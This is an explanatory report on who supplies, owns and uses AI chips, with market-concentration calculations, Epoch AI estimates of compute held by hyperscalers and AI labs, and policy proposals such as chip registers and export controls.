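# Governing Access to and Ownership of AI Compute When Few Firms Supply the Chips

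## How AI chips reach their users and where supply is concentrated

Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the many simple multiplications and additions that AI models require. The graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the US company Nvidia are the best known, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium do similar work. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and many of the people and companies that depend on them rent time over a network rather than own any. The research group Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

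A government, company or university that wants AI computing capacity has to decide who will own the chips, who will run them and whose work will run on them. Each choice affects who can see what the chips are doing, who can stop it, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Contracts determine part of this, and the rest depends on the supply chain, in which a handful of firms make the chips and many more buy, finance, house and rent them.

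### From lithography machine to user

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a disc of silicon. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all of them. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), so a rival could not appear quickly.

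ASML sells to chip factories. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and about 92% of all leading-edge processor manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, according to figures compiled by the economist Akimitsu in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of chips stacked beside the processor, and three companies supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory and processor into one working component. TSMC also does about 90% of this packaging, so a chip designer that found another factory for its processors might still need TSMC to finish them.

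The company whose name is on an AI chip usually does none of the manufacturing. Nvidia and its US rival AMD design chips and pay others to make them. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, Amazon designs Trainium, and Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. Three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) hold 74% of the market for the specialised software that chip designers use.

Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine. A data centre supplies the electricity, cooling and network connections. Finally, a cloud company sells time on the servers. Some of these sellers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Others are neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The user might be an AI developer, a hospital or a university laboratory.

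Some firms operate at several of these steps. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains its own models in them and rents out capacity. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), reports that Google and Amazon remain among Nvidia's main buyers while selling their own chips to outsiders. Customers of either company may therefore be renting chips that it wants for its own use.

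### Owner, operator and user

The owner has legal title to the chips, the operator runs them, and the user is the party whose work runs on them. One company can be all three, as Google is when it trains a model on its own TPUs. The roles can also be split among three companies. According to Epoch AI, in 2024 OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft, which rented some of its compute from Oracle. When OpenAI's model runs on a chip rented through both companies, Oracle owns the chip and Microsoft operates it as part of its cloud service.

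(The case is a little too clean. A company that rents out servers often keeps its own staff in the building, so Oracle might do part of the operating.)

OpenAI knows what the computation is for, but Microsoft, as the operator, knows much less. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what an operator can normally observe: how many chips a customer uses, of what type, at what times, and how much internet traffic passes through them. From this, the operator can make a fair guess at whether the customer is training a model or serving one to the public, since serving needs constant traffic, but it cannot tell what the model is for. If Oracle only holds title and collects rent, it may see nothing beyond the payments.

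Whoever possesses a chip can stop the work running on it because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, they can cut its network connection or electricity. An owner without physical or administrative access has to rely on a contract and, ultimately, a court to enforce it. The split between owning and using chips is widest among the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic relied almost entirely on such companies for theirs.

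### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how few firms control a market is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It takes each firm's percentage share $s_i$, squares it, and adds up the results:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms most of the weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In 2023, US competition agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

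Akimitsu gives high-bandwidth memory a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174. That figure is based on market shares from the last quarter of 2025, when SK Hynix held 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

$$57^2 + 22^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}249 + 484 + 441 = 4{,}174$$

That concentration is equivalent to about 2.4 firms of equal size. By the second quarter of 2026 the shares were 50%, 33% and 18%, which gives an index of 3,913. The leader may have changed since. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung passed SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. This changes little for buyers, because the index cannot fall below 3,333 with three suppliers, however evenly they divide the market. Only a fourth supplier would bring it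 much lower. More capacity would also help, but Counterpoint's analysts, in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), expect the main new memory factories to open only in 2028, and find that customers now focus more on securing supply than on negotiating price.

Cloud services look much less concentrated. Akimitsu's concentration index for them is 1,410. Squaring and adding the top three firms' market shares for the third quarter of 2025, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), gives the same figure: Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The full index would be slightly higher because this sum omits smaller firms. A year later the same three held 26%, 19% and 16%, for an index of 1,293, and including the next six companies adds only 53 points.

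The larger problem with the cloud figure is that it is based on revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary storage and databases. Akimitsu labels it a proxy for installed computing capacity. Meta, one of the largest owners of AI chips, does not appear in the ranking. A low cloud index is therefore weak evidence that AI compute is spread across many owners.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
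|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators (AI chips) | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud services | top three, 63% | 1,410 |

Akimitsu is the source for every row except the index for accelerators, for which the paper reports only Nvidia's leading share of 86%. That share alone contributes 86², or 7,396, to the index. If a single rival held the remaining 14%, the total would be 7,592, so the index must lie between those two figures.

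### Counting chips by capacity

The 86% figure depends on what is counted. Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips means little, and revenue shares reflect prices as well as capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's capacity in H100e is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, and this is multiplied by the number of chips to get a total. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. In real work, a chip can fall well short of its peak rate.

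US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the product is the same. For this reason, the two measures usually rank chips alike, but they can differ. If a new chip handled 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones, its TPP would be one and a half times what its 8-bit speed alone would give, but its H100e rating would not change.

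Nvidia's lead is smaller when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e, Google at 976,000, AMD at 226,000, Amazon at 221,000 and Huawei at 132,000. Nvidia's share is therefore 65.5%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 4,800. Price probably explains much of the gap. Nvidia's top chips sell for about $30,000 each at a 75% margin, according to 财联社, whereas Google has mostly obtained TPUs for its own use at the price its suppliers charge.

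The lower figure is better for estimating where the world's computing capacity comes from, but the higher one better describes the market for buyers who want to own chips, because Google and Amazon kept most of their chips in their own data centres until recently. The buyer's country also matters. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese designers such as Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head now supply more than half of China's own market.

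About 150 companies are working on over 200 AI chip designs, according to a count cited by 财联社. New entrants may give buyers more choice and push prices down. But a leading-edge chip still has to be made in a factory with ASML's machines, and it usually needs HBM and TSMC's packaging as well, so new designers have to wait on the same suppliers as existing ones.

Akimitsu distinguishes two risks to buyers that a high index alone does not separate: a rise in price and a loss of supply. A higher input price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds a tenth of one percent, but the chip cannot be made if the metal stops arriving. Gallium is a real example of the supply risk. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, for an index of 9,804, and it banned exports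 to the United States in 2024.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern AI through compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties, and rate none of the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on any. Their study treats the four as properties of compute in general, but some come from the chip and others from the market around it. That difference matters to anyone deciding how widely to spread ownership.

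AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it. Each chip can also do only so much work in a second. A published algorithm is different because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and its author cannot take it back. Every chip remains excludable however many owners there are, but spreading chips among independent owners makes it harder to keep a particular user away from compute altogether. If one company held all the chips, its refusal would be enough, but a user turned away by 999 of a thousand independent operators could still go to the last one.

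Quantifiability is also a property of the chip itself. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, which makes units such as H100e and TPP workable. When ownership is spread more widely, each chip is still as easy to measure, but the total is harder to add up because more parties have to report what they hold. An international registry of AI chips, one of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would address this problem.

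AI chips are easier to detect when they are gathered in one place. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, which is hard to hide from a power company. The cluster would be just as visible if a hundred universities owned it jointly. If each university instead kept its 200 chips on its own campus, each would run a load of about 255 kilowatts, which is much easier to miss among the other buildings. Regardless of who owns the chips, some data centres are harder to detect because they are underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding a building does not reveal what runs in it. Heim and colleagues add that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute that any given capability requires, and smaller clusters are easier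 to overlook.

Wider ownership of finished chips does not make the supply chain less concentrated. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia hold the same positions however many parties buy the chips. A state with authority over one of those firms can still restrict new supply, as the United States has done through export controls, and the seller can set its own conditions. That leverage is strongest before delivery. Once the chips are installed, refusing to sell more does not stop the work already running on them. Stopping that work requires the operator's cooperation or a law that binds the operator.

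## Measuring who owns and uses the chips

A law that binds operators is of little use if the government does not know who holds the chips. Companies rarely publish how many they have, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI does this in four steps and publishes its methods. It estimates how many chips each maker sold, assigns them to owners, converts them to H100e, and estimates how much capacity the largest AI developers use. The last step needs separate evidence because some of the biggest users rent nearly all the capacity they use.

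### Counting the chips sold

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips it sold. To estimate that number, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments on its results, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price. These uncertain prices come from press reports and analysts. For the H100 and its upgrade, the H200, Epoch AI uses a 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000.

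Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so it equals 3 million chips as usually counted. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell figure is 15% too low, which is respectable for an outside estimate.

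Estimates for the other makers involve more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates a price per chip from the likely production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' estimates of volume. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, using figures Amazon had disclosed. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% after experts commented on its assumptions. These estimates are probably difficult partly because chips that a company designs for its own data centres have no market price.

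### Assigning the chips to owners

Google and Amazon kept their own TPUs and Trainium chips through 2025, so the owners of those chips are easy to identify. Owners of Nvidia's chips are harder to identify because the company discloses only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI relies on analysts to estimate each customer's share of that half. In January 2025 Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The research firm Omdia estimated purchases in 2024 by number of chips: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. The two sets of estimates rank the four companies they both cover in the same order, though they may draw on some of the same industry contacts.

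Neither covers 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity as the year before. Epoch AI extends the shares into 2025 and checks some of them against capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That is implausible for a company expanding so quickly in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

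A share of revenue is also not quite a share of chips, because large buyers pay less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If hyperscalers take a fraction $h$ of the chips at a discount $d$, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the analysts' shares.

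Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's chip holdings from its electricity capacity. CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. From that growth and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, Epoch AI infers that CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 852,000 H100s at the end of 2025, including some chips still waiting for power. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

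Chips sold to companies in mainland China form one group, with no breakdown by company. Most of the remaining chips fall into a category called "Other", which includes dozens of neoclouds, government-backed projects outside the United States, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for their own use.

Epoch AI uses "owner" more loosely than "holder of legal title", because it wants to show which companies control the chips. It warns against using its figures to value anyone's assets. For example, it credits the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, with all of Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, although outside investors own part of it. Someone who needs to know which creditor could seize the chips has to read the contracts.

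The conversion to H100e uses 16-bit speed instead for chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. Inference, or running a finished model for users, depends more on memory. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year when inference capacity grew 4.6-fold. Two owners with equal H100e could therefore serve quite different numbers of people.

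### Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, and that TPUs supplied almost 4 million of that. Meta held about a tenth of the total.

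Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure excludes chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips, and the smuggled amount could be large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for all the Nvidia capacity China had bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. But even the top of the smuggling range is about 8% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

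These ownership figures stop at the end of 2025 and go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A newer Epoch AI dataset on where chips end up shows that 72% of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A chip's location doesn't reliably indicate who owns it, since US hyperscalers often build abroad, and it doesn't establish who operates the data centre. The 5% and 10% figures for China were published seven months apart and may treat smuggled chips differently, so the gap between them does not mean that foreigners own half the chips in China.

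### Estimating use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five developers, and the quality of the evidence varies widely among them. Of the two that rent, OpenAI is the better documented. It disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation, and calculates how much computing each type of chip does per megawatt. Adjusting for possible errors in the disclosure raises the 2025 figure from 1,900 to about 1,950 megawatts. At roughly 890 H100e per megawatt, that is 1.74 million H100e.

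An estimate based on OpenAI's spending is nearly the same. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at going rates implies about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Epoch AI also assumes that about half of Anthropic's capacity consisted of Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. At an average of 865 H100e per megawatt, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's spending matches its estimated capacity less closely than OpenAI's does. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but had, according to the memo, about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips,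 rapid growth late in the year or an overstated figure in the memo could explain the difference.

Google DeepMind sits inside a company that owns chips, so its estimate starts from Google's whole fleet. Epoch AI takes about 4.98 million H100e as owned and 69% of that as running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief said that around half of its AI computing served the cloud business in 2025. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's models, because businesses use Gemini through Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

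$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

That share of 3.42 million gives roughly 1.58 million H100e. The 35% could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the 57% anywhere from 40% to 80%, so DeepMind's total is much less certain than OpenAI's.

Meta Superintelligence Labs poses the same problem, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI attributes about half of Meta's running chips to the lab and calls its range for that share "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest of the five to estimate because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres.

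Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on September 9, gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median use (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
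| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The documentation has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

Epoch AI gets the intervals by running each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and keeping the middle 90% of the results. Choosing the inputs and their ranges takes some judgement, so the intervals partly reflect that judgement. Even when two companies' intervals overlap, it can be clear which total is larger. If both totals depend on how many chips Nvidia sold, an error in that number moves both in the same direction. But the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind rest on largely separate evidence, so the overlap between them means either could have been ahead.

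The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's cumulative total at the end of 2025 at 12 to 16 million, so the five developers probably used less than half of it. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and many other uses. The user dataset currently covers only large US developers, so it omits the leading Chinese ones.

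The order may have changed during 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### How concentrated ownership is

The ownership shares are enough to put a floor under the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Google has 25%, which leaves 46% for the other four hyperscalers. A given total produces the smallest sum of squares when it is split equally, so each of the four gets 11.5%:

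$$25^2 + 4 \times 11.5^2 = 625 + 529 = 1{,}154$$

An uneven split among the four would change the sum little. If they held 16%, 12%, 10% and 8%, it would be 1,189. Smaller owners also add little. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 4.3% of the chips sold. If no other owner outside the top five had more, the remaining 29% of the world's compute could add at most 29 × 4.3, or about 125 points. The true index is probably a little over 1,200, well below the US threshold of 1,800.

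The index for chip designers was about 4,800, based on H100e shipped in the last quarter of 2025. That is equivalent to about two equal firms, while the ownership index of 1,154 is equivalent to nearly nine. Ownership is clearly more spread out than supply, but the ratio of the two figures means little because they describe different markets. The supply index covers one quarter's shipments, whereas the ownership index covers a stock built up over several years. Google's TPUs count in both indexes because Google both supplies and owns them.

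The ownership index also does not measure how much choice renters have. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and Google used about half of its capacity itself.

### Large users that own almost nothing

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025 but owned almost none of it, partly because chips are expensive to buy. Its capacity grew by about 1.36 million H100e during the year. Adding that capacity by buying Nvidia GB200s, which provide about 2.5 H100e each and cost $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, would have cost $18–23 billion before buildings and cooling. OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025, which also covered its older capacity, was $16.3 billion. The hyperscalers could draw on large profits from other businesses to pay for chips.

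A company that ranks high among users can currently train large models, run many experiments and serve hundreds of millions of people, but its rank is weak evidence of whether it could continue if its suppliers declined to renew. The ranking of owners is better evidence, because the owner decides who gets the chips when a contract ends. Until then, the contract also binds the owner. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical.

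Large users also have power over small owners. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of CoreWeave's revenue. CoreWeave owns its chips, but it would be in serious trouble if either customer left.

A developer can benefit from compute it doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI cannot move to research. This capacity may be equal to as much as a quarter of what OpenAI rents for itself. Epoch AI tries to leave it out of OpenAI's total, but includes the equivalent for Anthropic, roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic pays for it. The choice is defensible, but it makes the gap between the two companies look slightly smaller than the gap in compute that each could direct.

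Anthropic may soon rank high on both lists. It has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which aims to deliver a gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, they would provide 1.38 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. It is less clear who will own them, because the order seems to be for a data centre project with a complicated ownership structure.

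### Common errors

Companies often announce chips years before installing them. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200s for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, where it supplies OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 Blackwell chips were in place by September of that year, and installation was still incomplete in April 2026. Contracts can be even more misleading about current use. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports $800 billion in chip contracts, which cover what Anthropic intends to use over many years, and a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) avoids the confusion by listing Nvidia chips as deployed, installing or announced.

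Delivered chips may also sit idle for weeks or months in server factories and half-finished data centres, which is why Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100e as sold by the end of 2025 but only 12 to 16 million as running. Any percentage share therefore depends on which total is used. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e was 9% of the chips sold but 11% to 15% of those running.

Crediting an AI lab with all the chips its parent company owns overstates the lab's compute. DeepMind and OpenAI probably had similar amounts of compute, but DeepMind would appear to have nearly three times as much if it were credited with all of Google's 5 million H100e. The difference between what a company owns and what its lab uses can also change within months. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, which competes directly with SpaceX's own lab. Adding owners' and users'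 figures together counts every rented chip twice.

Even careful analysts can mishandle the "Other" category. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Leaving out every owner except the five hyperscalers is a larger error, because their shares then add up to 100% and the minimum index rises from 1,154 to 2,289. Treating all other owners as a single owner wrongly raises it to 1,995. Both figures are above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

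The small owners in "Other" may deserve more attention from regulators than their share suggests. Most of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, and public data is scarcest for these firms.

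## Deciding how widely compute should be spread

The number of firms that supply chips and the number of parties that own them are separate choices. The small firms in Epoch AI's "Other" category, for example, own chips from the same few factories that supply Google and Microsoft. A government can act on supply by restricting exports of chip-making machines, and on ownership by subsidising university clusters or discouraging sales to small buyers. People who argue about "concentrated compute" often mean only supply or only ownership.

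### Four combinations

| Combination | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers, few owners | Counting chips, inspecting sites, stopping a particular user | Finding another provider after a refusal, limiting the owners' own power |
| Few suppliers, many owners | Counting chips at the factory, finding another provider | Following chips after the sale, buying any when stock is short |
| Many suppliers, few owners | Bargaining over chip prices, surviving the loss of a supplier | Tracking new production, renting on fair terms |
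| Many suppliers, many owners | Escaping pressure from any one company or government | Stopping a dangerous use everywhere |

Today's market lies between the first two rows, because ownership is more spread out than supply. The third row is plausible, because Google and Amazon have each added a supplier by designing their own chips. This helps Google and Amazon, but their customers still rent from the same few owners.

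A government that starts with few owners can allow more later, but to take chips back from a thousand owners it would have to buy them or use force. Concentration may also be hard to undo, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes power built on AI infrastructure as nearly impossible to reverse once established. A cautious government therefore doesn't automatically have reason to prefer few owners.

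### Keeping supply narrow or loosening it

The fullest case for narrow supply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day judged it too dangerous. Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and ensure that only those data centres receive new chips. The last step is feasible because so few factories make the chips.

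The plan targets training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, its developer has no reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants export controls on chip-making equipment to keep factories from spreading to more countries. Barnett would also limit how much compute small buyers can purchase directly and give them access through the cloud instead.

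How much time this buys depends on algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the same training fits on 1,000 chips after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. That is 4.2 years at the slow end of the range and 1.1 years at the fast end, before counting any improvement in the chips. Barnett's plan accordingly restricts some AI research too, which is a far more intrusive measure than counting chips. A government that would never accept limits on research should expect narrow supply to give it a few years of control at most.

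Vipra and Myers West argue in *Computational Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, that concentrated compute supply lets dominant firms overcharge the customers who depend on them, and that a failure at one firm can harm everyone who depends on it at once. A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warned that incumbents can squeeze new AI labs through exclusive supply deals.

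Control of chips can also extend into neighbouring markets. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is inquiring into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. The fear is that these developers will become tied to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. European authorities are examining that pledge, although Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million would normally be too small to trigger a merger review there.

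These complaints mostly concern chip designers and software and cloud companies, whereas Barnett's tracking depends on factories and the machines inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Ten rivals to Nvidia could enter the market and a regulator could still track their chips, provided all ten used those plants.

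The two aims do conflict at TSMC and ASML. A second supplier would lower prices and reduce the damage from a war or earthquake in Taiwan, but it would also give inspectors more to watch. Barnett's minimum condition would ease the conflict by allowing chip-making equipment into countries likely to accept later inspection, where a new factory would make tracking only slightly harder.

### Spreading compute among allies

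In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose that democracies build data centres together and keep the supply chain under allied control. Most AI compute is in the United States, but power shortages and local opposition are making it harder to build there. Some customers will also need computing nearby or inside their own borders. The coalition would be a loose network rather than a formal body, and it could give its members preferential access to chips.

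A government that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and require its operator to work with local partners. The plan from Phillips-Robins and colleagues changes where chips are, but changes who owns them only if partner governments or companies buy a stake. They concede that a data centre built by Microsoft in Kenya is still largely a foreign operation, but argue that a company that has sunk money into a country is easier to regulate than one serving it from another continent. Their argument is convincing for taxes and inspections, but less so for continuity of service, because replacement chips and model updates would still come from abroad.

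A second objection is that building more compute speeds up the race. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground on their rivals without speeding up AI progress overall. They also say a clear lead would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety. But most of their domestic proposals, such as quicker permits and grid connections, add capacity, and a rival that sees the coalition pulling ahead may well respond by building faster.

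Barnett adds that restraint becomes harder to negotiate as AI development spreads to more countries. Barnett expects Washington and Beijing each to bring their allies into an agreement, so this matters less for close US allies than for countries that align with neither. India could be one of those countries, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues count its electricity supply towards the coalition's strength.

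### Does narrow supply make wide ownership safe?

One could try to combine the two camps' aims by keeping the factories few, counting every chip as it leaves, and then letting anyone buy. The counting is practical. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and a central register would list its owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes updating the register with every later sale, and estimates that such a system could be ready in under a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes penalizing the last registered holder if a chip goes missing, which would give each seller a reason to vet the next buyer.

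Random audits could check the register without inspecting every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips has gone missing, an audit of $n$ chips chosen at random finds at least one gap with a probability of about

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5,000 chips are missing out of 100,000, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 6%.

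The same formula applies however many owners there are, but inspection takes more work when there are more of them. If one owner keeps all the chips at one site, the inspector can make all 60 checks in one trip, and a single missing chip is grounds for searching the whole stock. If 500 owners hold 200 chips each, the 60 checks require visits to nearly 60 places, and a missing chip at one of them reveals only that owner's losses.

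Having few chip suppliers is not enough to control resale, as the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China shows. Rental is a separate gap, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in a Malaysian data centre without the chip moving or changing owner. The chip's entry in the register would therefore stay correct.

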